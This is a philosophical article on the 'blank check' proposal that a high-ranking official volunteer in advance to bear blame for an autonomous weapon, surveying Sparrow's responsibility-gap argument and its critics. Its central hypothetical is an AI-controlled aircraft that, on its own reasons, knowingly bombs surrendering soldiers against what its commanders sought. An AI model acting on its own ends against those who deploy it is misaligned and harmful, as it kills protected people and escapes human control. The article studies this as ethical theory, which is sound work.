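# The Blank Check Proposal for Responsibility Gaps in Autonomous Weapons

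## Sparrow's argument that no one can answer for an autonomous weapon

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high military or political rank could volunteer, publicly and in advance, to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse the use of such weapons. They were answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued six years earlier that it is wrong for armies to use these weapons because nobody could justly be held responsible for the killings.

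### Responsibility for machines that learn

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), who was writing about learning machines in general, not weapons. *The responsibility gap* begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it has a flaw. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and so takes over control of it from the maker. Control makes this arrangement fair, because on Matthias's account a person is responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them.

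A machine that keeps learning while it works upsets this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since installation, and that no one could have predicted what it would do that day. Such a system also learns partly by making errors, so better programming would not remove them all. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes a harm for which someone ought to bear responsibility, but no one can justly bear it.

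"Responsible" has several senses here. A frayed brake cable is causally responsible for a crash if it brought the crash about, though no one would blame the cable. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if they are a fitting target of praise or blame for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts of moral responsibility require a causal connection between the person and the outcome. Legal responsibility is liability to a penalty or to a claim for compensation. It does not imply blame, as Simpson and Müller (2015) point out in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, because strict liability holds a party liable for every failure of a product, whether or not the party was careless. Philosophers also speak of answerability, which is owing others a response for an outcome, whether or not one deserves blame for it. Matthias mostly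 treats moral and legal responsibility together. Sparrow also means both, and explicitly excludes merely causal responsibility.

### The bombing of the surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) neither cites Matthias nor uses his term, though later writers have connected their arguments. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers. The soldiers have laid down their weapons, have made clear that they want to surrender, and pose no threat. He stipulates that the machine decided to attack with full knowledge of the situation and the consequences, and did not misread its target or its orders. It had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that it wanted to frighten the troops who were watching. A human pilot who did the same would immediately be charged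 with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine made the decision.

In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate, Oimann (2023) separates easy cases from hard ones. In the easy cases, someone uses the weapon to commit a crime, as when an engineer deliberately programs it to hunt civilians or an operator launches it to carry out an unlawful attack. In the hard cases, the weapon does harm although no one acted maliciously or carelessly. Sparrow's stipulation makes his case a hard one and also rules out a malfunction.

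Sparrow's argument also applies only to an unusual kind of machine. Many weapons can pick a target from a list of signatures, but the machine he describes acts on reasons that depend on its own internal states, and it revises those states as it learns. He calls them its "desires", "beliefs" and "values", in quotation marks because he does not assume that the machine feels anything. He holds that to act autonomously in this strong sense is to act from one's own ends, and that nobody else is then responsible for the act.

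### The premises and Sparrow's reasons for them

The argument runs as follows.

1. An army fights justly only if there is someone whom we can justly hold responsible for each death it causes.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmers responsible for the killings of an autonomous weapon, because the machine's choices are its own.
3. We cannot justly hold the commanding officer responsible, because the officer does not control those choices.
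4. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because it cannot suffer and therefore cannot undergo punishment.
5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow counts the demand for a responsible person among the requirements of jus in bello, the part of just war theory that governs conduct during a war. He grounds it mainly in respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people when no one will accept responsibility for the decision, or could bear it, treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to learn who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. He also argues that without identifiable culprits nobody can prosecute war crimes, and armies would behave worse. The requirement is less strict than premise 1 suggests, because Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that some deaths will have no culprit. A weapon violates the requirement when its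 nature typically makes it impossible to find one. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, since the person who lays a mine doesn't decide who will step on it.

The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong people, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. More importantly, a machine that learns from its surroundings may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow says that blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

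The officer is the harder case, because armies already have a rule that seems to apply. When a long-range shell lands off target and kills the wrong people, the officer who decided to fire is responsible, since that decision included accepting the risk. Sparrow agrees that the same rule would cover autonomous weapons if autonomy were only unpredictability. But then a more autonomous weapon would simply be a less accurate one, and the armies that want these weapons expect them to be more accurate than ordinary bombs. Autonomous weapons differ from artillery because they choose their targets. The officer's orders influence that choice without determining it, and the less control the orders give the officer, the less fair it is to blame the officer for the result.

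This is the weakest step in the argument. Sparrow says that "at some point" blame becomes unfair, but he does not say where, and he admits that the sense in which the machine "could" do otherwise remains somewhat mysterious. He also concedes in a note that others can share responsibility for an autonomous agent's act, for instance by creating the circumstances in which it acts. An officer who launches the weapon surely does this. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander controlled whether the weapon was activated and could foresee that it might make errors. That seems enough to make an officer answerable for the launch. It is less clear that it makes the officer a war criminal when the machine knowingly committed the massacre.

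Sparrow argues that a machine can be morally responsible only if it can appropriately be blamed or praised, and so punished or rewarded. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us. His test is whether, if we later found that the robot was innocent, we would feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. A machine that passed this test would be a moral person. Its destruction in battle would then matter as a soldier's death does, and the army would no longer have its reason for sending machines to fight in place of people.

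### Too autonomous to be a tool, too unlike a person to punish

The argument therefore applies only to machines that fall between things with little or no autonomy and full moral agents. Things with little or no autonomy play only a causal part in an outcome, and if anyone is responsible, it is the person who put them there. Full moral agents are responsible for their own actions. The machines in between have enough ends of their own that whoever launched them is no longer responsible for what they do, but too little moral personality to be responsible themselves.

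Sparrow argues that the band is real because child soldiers are already in it. They decide and act without their commanders' full control, but they do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. The difficulty does not depend on their being unreliable, since a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. When an army of children kills civilians, Sparrow says, the deaths are senseless because no one is responsible for them.

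Sparrow thought that no weapon of 2007 was in the band. He placed the cruise missiles and drones of the time "well below its bottom limit", along with a munition then in development that was meant to search 33 square miles for targets and choose how to configure its own warhead. He remarked that children are far more autonomous than any robot then existing. Champagne and Tonkens also stress how narrow the range of machines is. Oimann cites a United Nations report about a more recent weapon, the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to its operator. If it did, it was an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense. But recognising targets by machine learning falls far short of choosing one's own ends, and there is nothing in that account to show that the Kargu-2 was in Sparrow's band.

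An army could try to avoid the responsibility gap by having a person approve every attack. Sparrow grants that this would work in the short to medium term, but he doubts that it would last, because combat is getting too fast for human decisions and the enemy will attack the communication links. He adds that a force whose weapons must wait for permission will be at a disadvantage against one whose weapons don't have to.

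### Risk and punishment

Simpson and Müller reject the lesson Sparrow draws from the comparison with child soldiers. They point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around Uganda. Kony and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Arming someone who lacks the competence to use a weapon is negligent, they argue, like giving a learner the keys to a car and staying at home, and so is arming a nearly autonomous robot. They are surely right about Kony, and the example shows that a killer's limited autonomy does not by itself excuse those who armed him. It is less relevant to an officer who deploys a thoroughly tested machine for a lawful purpose, since that officer has not obviously been negligent.

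Simpson and Müller also deny that responsibility for each death is the crucial question. They compare weapons to a bridge, which engineers must build to a certain standard of reliability, or "tolerance level". If a flood expected once in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, the deaths may be nobody's fault. For weapons, they think the crucial question is whether the risk is fairly distributed. An army may use robots only if a force that includes them poses a lower risk of unjust death to the enemy's non-combatants than an all-human army would, and only if that risk is as low as technology allows. Some non-combatants would still die with no one to blame, but all of them would have been safer beforehand, much as villagers on a flood plain are safer below a sound dam even though it might burst.

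Simpson and Müller's answer works well for malfunctions, though Sparrow had already allowed for accidents. It is weaker for the massacre he describes. Cogley (2023), in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, objects that their examples, such as software that tells armoured vehicles from ordinary cars, lack the degree of autonomy that creates the problem. He adds that a better-trained battalion might also meet both of their conditions, and if one of its soldiers committed a war crime, we would still ask whether she deserved punishment.

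Cogley would rather punish the robot. He imagines a machine with what he calls machine guilt. It would register that it has done wrong and how seriously, acknowledge this to its critics, and change its future conduct. He argues that such a machine could deserve blame without feeling pain. He concedes that treatment which does not harm its object may not strictly count as punishment, but thinks it could serve the same function. Zając (2020), in *Punishing Robots*, considers each purpose of punishment. Switching a robot off incapacitates it, and retraining rehabilitates it. Orders can deter it if they make the success of its mission depend on sparing civilians. Only retribution requires suffering, and Zając gives retribution little weight against the soldiers' lives that robots might save.

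Zając's argument about deterrence assumes a robot committed to the task its commander sets, but Sparrow's machine has its own goals. Switching off or retraining the machine also wouldn't give the victims' relatives the responsible person whom Sparrow says they are owed. Cogley's reply is more fundamental because it disputes the link between blame and suffering. But it applies only to robots built to take criticism to heart, and Cogley himself thinks it would be wrong to deploy robots without this capacity where innocent people are present.

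### Assigning the blame to the officer

Sparrow writes that, as long as machines remain in the band, the only possible solution seems to be to assign responsibility to a suitable individual, presumably the officer who orders their use. That would give the enemy someone to hold responsible. He rejects this solution as unfair, because officers would risk punishment for things they could not control, and an army would meet its obligation to the enemy by doing a grave injustice to its own people. He concludes that deploying the weapons is unfair either to those they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame. Sparrow discusses responsibility that other people assign to an officer, but not an officer who volunteers for it.

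## How the blank check is meant to work

Champagne and Tonkens accept most of Sparrow's argument, including his claim that it is unfair to assign the blame to the commanding officer. But they think he overlooked that the officer could assign it to herself. They call this blank check responsibility because everyone knows she is responsible, but she does not know how much she will have to answer for, like someone who has signed a blank check.

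### What the signer agrees to

In the main version of the proposal, the highest person in command, such as a president or a general, decides whether to deploy the weapons. She knows that the machines make their own decisions, and she publicly recognises that they cannot bear responsibility. Before they go into action, she accepts the blame for whatever they do, whether they behave normally or abnormally, and even if nothing constrains their choices. No one may force her to accept it. If the machines then commit a crime, others may justly blame and punish her. Champagne and Tonkens mention loss of rank or office, fines and imprisonment as punishments. In exchange, she has the prestige of a high position and gets the praise if the machines do something admirable. Champagne and Tonkens concede that it is less intuitive to praise someone who had little to do with a success, but they think the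 praise could be a vital part of the bargain.

Someone must accept responsibility for an autonomous robot before its release. Champagne explains in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) that after release, the robot's developers can excuse themselves by pointing out that nothing they did caused its particular choice. Any pressure on them must therefore come while they can still decide not to release it.

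Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers. Under the blank check proposal, officials would first tell the president that the aircraft chooses its own targets and that nobody can predict all of its choices. She would then publicly sign a statement accepting the blame for anything it does, and send it into battle. If investigators of the massacre found no negligence by the programmers and no malfunction, Sparrow would conclude that nobody is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens would hold the president responsible because she signed, and she might go to prison. If she had refused to sign, the aircraft should have stayed on the ground. If someone had forced her to sign, she would not be liable, but that person arguably would be.

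This gives the victims' relatives a named person to hold responsible, but it is less clear that it gives them the explanation Sparrow says they are also owed. The president can say why she deployed the aircraft, but not why it killed men who had laid down their weapons, because those reasons were the machine's.

### The argument in steps

The proposal answers Sparrow by way of the following argument.

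1. An army fights justly only if someone is justly responsible for what it does.
2. Neither the programmers nor the machine can be that person, and it is unfair to impose the responsibility on an officer.
3. A person who gives informed and unforced consent in advance can become responsible for acts that she did not cause.
4. A person of high military or political rank can give this consent for the acts of an autonomous weapon.
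5. So, if such a person has consented, someone is justly responsible for what the weapon does.
6. So the responsibility gap is not enough, by itself, to show that armies may never use these weapons.

The first two premises come from Sparrow. The third is new, and the argument depends on it. Sparrow leaves some room for it by writing that respect for the enemy requires that someone "should accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". A volunteer plainly accepts responsibility. But Sparrow means responsibility for the decision to kill, and the president decided to send out a machine that would make that decision itself.

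The conclusion is only that Sparrow's reason for a ban is incomplete, not that using the weapons is right. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still oppose the weapons because, for example, they make wars easier to start.

### Responsibility by agreement

Champagne and Tonkens call the link between the signer and the machine's acts "noncausal imputation" and compare it to the link between a word and its meaning. The word "chair" stands for chairs only because speakers have agreed to use it that way, so no one could discover the connection by examining the word or the furniture. Similarly, the president is connected to the bombing of the prisoners because she agreed to be, and no detective could trace the bombing back to a choice she made.

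"Noncausal" is a little misleading here, because a president who orders the aircraft into battle does contribute causally to the attack. Without her order, the aircraft would not have been there. But on Sparrow's assumptions, she did not cause its choice to attack those soldiers, so her consent has to make her responsible for that choice.

The comparison with words shows that people can create some relations by agreement, but not that responsibility is one of them. Speakers could have picked any other sound for chairs without injustice, whereas it matters a great deal whether the right person goes to prison. Promising is a closer parallel, because a promise creates a real obligation. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, reads the proposal this way, as a claim that people have a "normative power" to make themselves responsible by saying so, much as they can give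 permission.

If people can become responsible for something by declaring that they are, that power has limits. Champagne and Tonkens (2023) say in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot Harm* that nobody can become responsible in this way for what the Pope does tomorrow, because the Pope is already responsible for what he does. On their view, a person can accept responsibility for an autonomous robot because the robot cannot bear it.

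Champagne and Tonkens admit that their proposal resembles scapegoating, since a scapegoat also takes the blame for something he did not do. They say it removes the arbitrariness, however. A crowd chooses a scapegoat after the event without asking him, whereas the signer volunteers before anyone knows whether any harm will occur. They describe this as "vouching for" the machine, and in 2023 they added everyday examples, such as people vouching for friends who are looking for work and parents guaranteeing their grown children's mortgages.

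Consent removes much of what is unfair about scapegoating, because the signer was warned. But it doesn't settle whether she deserves the blame. A parent who guarantees a child's mortgage must pay if the child defaults, but the guarantee doesn't make the default the parent's fault.

### Patients, captains, commanders and parents

Champagne and Tonkens argue that consent can transfer responsibility by pointing to practices that people already accept, such as medical research. Researchers ask patients for informed consent before an experiment, and they say this consent passes at least some responsibility to the patient. Kiener specifies that the patient gives up the right to complain if certain risks materialise, as long as the doctors meet professional standards. The example shows that agreeing to something before the outcome is known can change what is fair afterwards.

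But the patient accepts a risk to her own body, while the president accepts blame for a risk to other people, who have not agreed to it. The patient also loses only a complaint against someone else, which is much less than becoming liable to punishment. And some responsibilities do not transfer even with her consent. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of research ethics the World Medical Association first adopted in 1964, responsibility for protecting participants always rests with the doctors and other researchers, and never with the participants, "even though they have given consent".

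The ship's captain is a better example, because responsibility comes with her role and she knows this when she agrees to take it. She accepts blame for what her officers do, even when no clear causal chain connects her to it. Champagne and Tonkens say that the Canadian Armed Forces assign responsibility for misconduct in the same way.

A captain's subordinates, however, can be punished themselves. If a sailor murders a prisoner, the sailor goes to prison for murder, and the captain is blamed for how she ran her ship. The signer of a blank check has no subordinate who can take the murderer's share of the blame, so she must take all of it. Captains can also train and discipline their crews, and they are blamed partly because they could have run the ship better.

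Champagne and Tonkens acknowledged in 2023 that examples involving human beings will always be imperfect. They imagine a parent who hires a neighbour to babysit because the neighbour promised to be good. The neighbour then kills the child. No one prosecutes the parent for murder, they say, because the neighbour is there to suffer the punishment. This explanation seems wrong, because no one would have prosecuted the parent instead if the neighbour had died before the trial. They could reply that the parent had not publicly vouched for the neighbour, but the example was supposed to help settle whether vouching would make a difference.

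Their third precedent is the Nuremberg trials, where courts found commanding officers partly responsible for what their troops had done. The closest legal doctrine is command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine shows that a person can be guilty in connection with killings that others carried out. But as the Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) notes, it applies to commanders who failed to act. Their guilt comes from that failure, whether or not they agreed beforehand to take the blame. A president who tested the aircraft carefully and had no chance to stop the attack has not failed in this way.

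The last comparison is with parents. Sparrow used it for the opposite purpose, to excuse the programmers. Champagne and Tonkens agree that parents are not responsible for what their grown children do, but reply that they are responsible for young children, who also have some autonomy. They say that being a parent partly means accepting this responsibility and raising the child to behave well. Both sides are right about parents, but they disagree over which kind of child the machine resembles. Yet even for young children, Champagne and Tonkens say only that a parent accepts partial responsibility where she intentionally fails in her duty to raise the child properly, so this comparison too depends on a failure by the parent.

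The examples therefore tend to support only one half of the third premise at a time. Patients and mortgage guarantors take on a burden other than blame by consenting, while negligent commanders and parents deserve blame for reasons other than consent. The captain comes closest to combining consent and blame, but her crew, unlike an autonomous weapon, can be punished.

### Whether the signer can refuse

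Champagne and Tonkens call accepting the blame a "nonnegotiable condition" of taking the position of authority, but they also insist that the signer must be willing. Both can hold if she is free to turn down the position. In 2023 they distinguished accepting a job and its well-defined duties from what they call framing, in which a group makes someone answerable in advance without her consent. They mention the word "voluntold" for cases where framing is presented as voluntary acceptance.

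This works for someone deciding whether to run for president, but less well for a general who has served for thirty years when her army adopts the weapons and who must now sign or resign. No one has threatened her with violence, but a research ethics board would hardly accept the consent of a patient who would lose her career by refusing. Champagne and Tonkens consider whether the offer itself might leave people worse off than if they never had to choose, but reply only that it need not.

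They also suggest written statements to protect people lower in the chain of command. A commander could formally declare that she is deploying the machines unwillingly, on orders, and accepts no responsibility for the outcome. Soldiers could do the same. This would presumably leave the responsibility with whoever gave the orders, which is a good reason to want the signature of the person at the top, since no superior can order that person to sign.

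Kiener argues that the proposal faces a conflict between giving commanders control over their liability and ensuring that someone is liable. If signing the blank check is a condition of the office, the commander chooses only once, when she takes the job and cannot reasonably foresee what harm she will be liable for. After that she is liable regardless of fault, whether or not she still wants to be. If she can instead decide while in the job whether to accept liability, she has more control, but whether anyone accepts it is left to chance, and the responsibility gap may stay open.

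A signer who also controls deployment can avoid this problem. Champagne and Tonkens say that holding the office would not require anyone to be willing to use the weapons. A president could accept, on taking office, that she will bear the blame for any autonomous weapon she deploys, and then decide not to deploy any. In that case there is no responsibility gap, because there are no killings by autonomous weapons. Kiener's objection remains strong against making a lower-ranking commander sign for machines that someone else has decided to use.

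It is harder to say what makes her consent informed. A patient in a trial hears about particular risks, whereas the president hears that the machine might do almost anything. Champagne and Tonkens answer that she knows the machine could do harm even though she cannot know that it will, and that she accepts responsibility for new kinds of harm as part of the bargain. Her acceptance is more a bet than an ordinary case of informed consent. They say that the gambler bears the moral burden of the gamble, but the people the machine kills suffer a greater harm without having placed the bet.

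### If no one signs

Under the proposal, an army should deploy autonomous weapons only if someone has first accepted responsibility for them. Champagne and Tonkens do not claim that anyone would or should accept that responsibility. They expect the prospect of punishment to make leaders more careful, and suggest that a survey of officers' willingness might even be enough to stop the weapons' development.

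A cynic might expect the massacres to continue, with a new president signing each time the last one goes to prison. Champagne and Tonkens reply that people learn from the past, so each disaster should make it less likely that someone in a prominent position will sign. They add that anyone who thinks armies will use whatever technology they have should prefer that they use it with a responsible person than without one. They also argue that the cynic cannot consistently predict repeated carnage under their proposal while assuming that everyone would obey a ban.

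The last point is fair, but it works only against a cynic who expects a ban to be obeyed perfectly. Someone could think that a ban would sometimes be broken and would still prevent more killing than a system of signatures. Their prediction about human learning also does not address the problem that each new signature satisfies the demand for a responsible person as well as the first did. The blank check itself does not require an army to stop after the third massacre, so the reason to stop would have to come from elsewhere in the ethics of war.

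### Why not build a more obedient machine?

Champagne and Tonkens discuss several suggestions for building weapons that cannot disobey, an approach that may seem simpler. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a "responsibility advisor", software that would show a commander the responsibility she takes on when she deploys a lethal robot. He also proposed giving the robot a numerical guilt value, which would restrain it once the value passed a threshold. Patrick Lin and colleagues, in a report for the US Navy's research office, proposed giving military robots a "slave morality", so that they would serve human ends and not choose their own.

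Champagne and Tonkens reply that Sparrow asked about a machine that can reject its rules, whereas these proposals describe one that cannot. Saying that the machine should have been built obedient is, they write, like saying "If only serial killers were kittens, the problem would be solved." They also object that a separate morality for slaves is a double standard, and that adopting one only where it solves a problem for us is arbitrary. An autonomous robot might freely choose to submit to human beings, but we could only hope that each robot would make that choice and keep to it.

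This argument is right as a defence of the philosophical question but much less persuasive as advice about what to build, and Champagne and Tonkens do not offer it as such advice. In 2023 they suggested that less autonomous robots might provide most or all of the practical benefits while keeping a traceable connection to human decisions.

Their reply also creates a problem for part of their own proposal. They say that a president who had to bear the blame would probably ensure that her robots followed international rules. If she could ensure this, the robots would not have the kind of autonomy that creates the gap, and she would be responsible for them in the ordinary way. If a robot can still reject its rules, she cannot guarantee what it will do, however much she tests and trains it.

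## Whether agreeing to be blamed can make a person blameworthy

The main objection to the blank check is that people deserve blame only if they were at fault, and agreeing to be blamed does not put anyone at fault. If the president tested the aircraft carefully, had good reason to deploy it, and could not have stopped it from bombing the surrendering soldiers, she did nothing wrong, even if she signed an agreement to accept the blame.

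### Blame without fault

Kiener developed this objection in 2022. On his definition, a person is at fault if she does something harmful or wrong, or fails to do something she must do, without a justification or an excuse. Taking a risk that turns out badly is not enough. The president would be justified if deploying the aircraft was the best thing to do, all things considered. She would have an excuse if she was blamelessly ignorant of something crucial. Kiener compares her to a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams.

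Kiener argues that blame requires fault under all the main theories of what blame is. If blame is a negative moral judgement of someone's conduct, there has to be something wrong with the conduct. If it is anger or resentment, it is fitting only towards someone who has done wrong. If it is a change in a relationship, such as ending a friendship, the other person must have given a reason for the change. Without fault, nothing would distinguish blame from sadness or disappointment. He says that a person can't make blame fitting by accepting it in advance, just as she can't make hatred fitting by declaring that she deserves it.

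The proposal therefore faces a dilemma, because signing does not make blame appropriate if the signer was not at fault, and it is redundant if she was. Kiener makes the same argument about criminal punishment, because a conviction condemns the offender for a wrong.

Criminal law includes some strict liability offences, for which prosecutors need not prove fault. Kiener replies that these are usually minor offences with little stigma, and that they normally place the burdens of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it. Responsibility for a massacre carries a terrible stigma, and a commander uses the weapon more for her country's benefit than her own.

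This objection is strongest against imprisoning the signer as a war criminal and much weaker against removing her from office. A football manager who agrees to resign if the team is relegated can fairly lose the job even if the relegation was not their fault. But fans who accept that the relegation was bad luck can't also blame the manager for it.

### Owing an answer

Kiener thinks a declaration can make a person answerable but not blameworthy. Besides explaining herself to those who were harmed, she may have to apologise, find out how they are coping, and take precautions against similar harm.

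Kiener's argument for this power starts from promises. The philosopher David Owens holds that promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others are obliged to do. If you promise to help me, I can hold you to it or release you. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest in having a right to an explanation, and not merely in hearing one. The right acknowledges that they have suffered more than a misfortune for an insurance company to process, and their power to insist on it or waive it gives them an active part in what happens next. People involved in the harm also have an interest in being able to give victims this right. Kiener concludes that if such interests are enough to explain the power to promise, they are enough to explain a power to make oneself answerable.

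He also draws on contractualism, the view that correct moral principles are those that nobody could reasonably reject. He argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that lets people take on this obligation, provided that it excludes blame and applies only to people with a connection to the harm.

Unlike the blank check, Kiener's power is available after the harm, when the victims may need an answer most. But the person who uses it must have been involved in developing or using the system, because an offer from a stranger would mean little to the victims, and might seem insulting or distract from those who ought to come forward. Kiener also thinks that an army could make answerability a condition of command, because explaining oneself is a much lighter burden than punishment. He accepts that this may leave nobody liable to blame.

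Goetze (2022) reaches a similar view in *Mind the Gap*, arguing that developers of autonomous systems must take responsibility for the harms their systems cause, even if they are not to blame for them. Goetze compares them to parents whose child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner. The parents did not pour it, but they should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. On this view, developers already have a duty to take responsibility, whereas Champagne and Tonkens's signer is free to refuse.

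### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener later came to think that a person can be answerable without any declaration. In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), he returned to Williams's lorry driver and argued that moral answerability can be strict, meaning that it does not require fault. According to his *AI and Responsibility* (2024), it is enough for answerability that a person caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she fulfilled that obligation.

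The driver meets this condition, since all drivers must guard against hitting pedestrians. If he dismissed the child's death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the family. He owes them an answer, though it may be only that he did his best and failed.

Many people meet the condition when an AI system does harm. Kiener gives the example of a self-driving vehicle, where engineers, testers, regulators and users all contribute to an accident they were obliged to guard against. One person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, so he concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. But nobody can practically question all of these people, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. A volunteer solves this problem by giving others permission to single her out.

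A signature could more plausibly commit someone to answering questions than create blame. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, a book that develops the same view, draws on the waiver of state immunity in international law. A state that waives its immunity allows a court to hear a claim against it, without admitting that the claim is true. Similarly, the president's signature could commit her to answering questions about the massacre, and her answers might or might not show that she was at fault.

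Kiener says blame is still appropriate if an inquiry finds fault, but he doubts anyone would need blame otherwise. His doubt is easier to accept for a traffic accident than for Sparrow's massacre. The dead soldiers' relatives could hear a full and honest answer from the president and still feel that a crime had gone unpunished, though punishing her would not put this right if she had committed no crime.

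### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard, who write on the ethics of military AI, also argued in 2022 that people can accept responsibility for an unpredictable weapon. They begin with four conditions that a person must meet to be morally responsible for an effect:

- **Intentionality:** she intended to bring it about.
- **Causality:** her decision or action was causally connected to it.
- **Consequence:** she understood the effects of what she was doing and their moral value.
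- **Choice:** she was free to choose among different courses of action.

They set the last condition aside because it depends on whether humans have free will, not on anything about weapons. The other three are hard to meet when nobody can predict what a weapon will do.

Taddeo and Blanchard object that the blank check assigns responsibility only nominally. They say it picks people out more by their rank than by what they intended, decided or did, and risks making them scapegoats. The objection isn't quite fair to a proposal that requires consent and lets the signer decide whether to deploy the weapon. It applies better to a version in which merely taking a high office counts as consent.

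Their alternative, which they call a moral gambit, is for the people who design, develop or deploy an unpredictable weapon to accept responsibility in advance for all its effects, while hoping that unwanted ones never occur. Nobody may force them to accept it, and it cannot simply come with a job. Military institutions should also help them make an informed decision, for instance by buying systems that people can interpret, training decision-makers in the technology, and auditing how the weapons are acquired and used.

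The gambit is very close to the blank check. A person who accepts responsibility for an unforeseen effect did not intend it or know that it would happen, so her acceptance has to make up for the absence of two of the four conditions. It is hard to see why acceptance could do this in the gambit if it can't in the blank check.

A clearer difference is that Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. They classify weapons by purpose, so a weapon meant to disable equipment is non-lethal even though it might accidentally kill someone. The army must reduce that risk as far as possible. With a lethal weapon, they argue, the person who accepts responsibility is gambling with other people's lives. Civilians have a right not to be attacked, and an army does not respect that right if it uses a weapon that may unpredictably select them as targets. Soldiers may have given up their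 right not to be killed, but only on the understanding that the enemy will kill them intentionally and out of military necessity, not because a gamble failed.

The argument about soldiers may rule out too much. A shell that drifts off course can kill soldiers nobody aimed at, yet armies are allowed to use artillery. Taddeo and Blanchard would have to explain why it is worse for a weapon to be unpredictable in choosing a target than in hitting one. If their restriction is still correct, it is wrong for anyone to take the gambit with the weapons for which Champagne and Tonkens designed the blank check.

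### The comparison with four alternatives

Champagne and Tonkens replied to these critics in 2023 by comparing the blank check with other ways of dealing with a robot's harms. They ask whether the person who answers for the harm volunteers or is chosen by others, and whether this happens before or after the harm. They now call the blank check "self-initiated prospective moral answerability", but they still mean that the signer may face blame and punishment if the robot does wrong, not only that she owes an explanation.

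| | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The person volunteers | Blank check | Martyr |
| Others choose the person | Framing | Scapegoat |

A fifth option is to pretend that the robot is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens compare this with the execution of a pig at Falaise in 1386. The pig had harmed infants, and the townspeople dressed it in a man's clothes before hanging it. Such a ceremony may satisfy the public, but Champagne and Tonkens deny that it is justice, especially if the pig's owner goes free. They also compare the pretence to "solving" illiteracy by acting as if illiterate people weren't people.

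Champagne and Tonkens reject framing and scapegoating as arbitrary, and they think framing is unjust even if the robot never harms anyone. They consider the objection that the law also holds people responsible after the event when they never explicitly agreed to it. They reply that taking part in a society with laws does not make someone responsible for the specific harms of a specific robot.

Champagne and Tonkens reject martyrdom because they think a moral community should not accept a martyr's offer to take the blame. If a Hollywood celebrity asked to go to jail for the genocide in Darfur, the right response would be to refuse. Martyrs also come forward only after the harm has happened, so relying on them would not prevent it, and there may not be enough of them. The philosopher David Enoch argues that a parent should in some sense take responsibility for a teenage son's crime, even if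 bad parenting did not cause it. Champagne and Tonkens answer that the son already has a particular parent, whereas a robot has none.

This is a good reason not to imprison martyrs, but it does not refute Kiener. He would also turn the celebrity away, because she had no involvement. By contrast, an engineer who worked on the robot and comes forward to explain and apologise offers the victims something they can reasonably want, and nobody has to punish her for it.

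The comparison shows that volunteering in advance is fairer than being framed or made a scapegoat, but blaming the volunteer might still be unjust even if it is the best of the five options. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that someone answers for the harm and nobody is blamed. Champagne and Tonkens assume that people need someone to blame because robots, unlike tornadoes, are made by humans.

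Champagne and Tonkens respond to the charge that this responsibility is only nominal by saying that moral practices can change, so people may come to accept blank checks as natural. They acknowledge that defenders of blaming robots make the same prediction about their own proposal. They reject that proposal because a practice can become accepted without being just, but this objection applies equally to the blank check.

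### From the president to the person who presses the button

Champagne and Tonkens also extend the proposal from weapons to all autonomous robots. The signer is now the person who activates the robot. That person need not hold high rank, though Champagne and Tonkens expect early signers to be prominent because the first autonomous robots will be rare and expensive. They think it will always be clear who must answer for a robot, because it does nothing until someone switches it on, even though financiers, engineers and many others contribute to it. They leave open whether one signature would be enough for a single AI that runs many robots at once.

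In an army, the person who switches on the weapon might be a junior soldier following orders. If the president gives the order and a corporal presses the button, it would be perverse for the corporal to go to prison. The original version of the proposal avoided this problem by seeking the signature of someone whom no superior could command.

The new version also changes the link between the signer and the harm. The original proposal applied even if only the agreement connected the signer to the robot's actions. Champagne and Tonkens now say they weaken the causality condition so that activating the robot is enough to satisfy it. They point out that without the signature, nobody would have activated the robot and the harm would not have happened. They write that "consensually-accepted indirect fault will do", at least when no other kind of fault is available.

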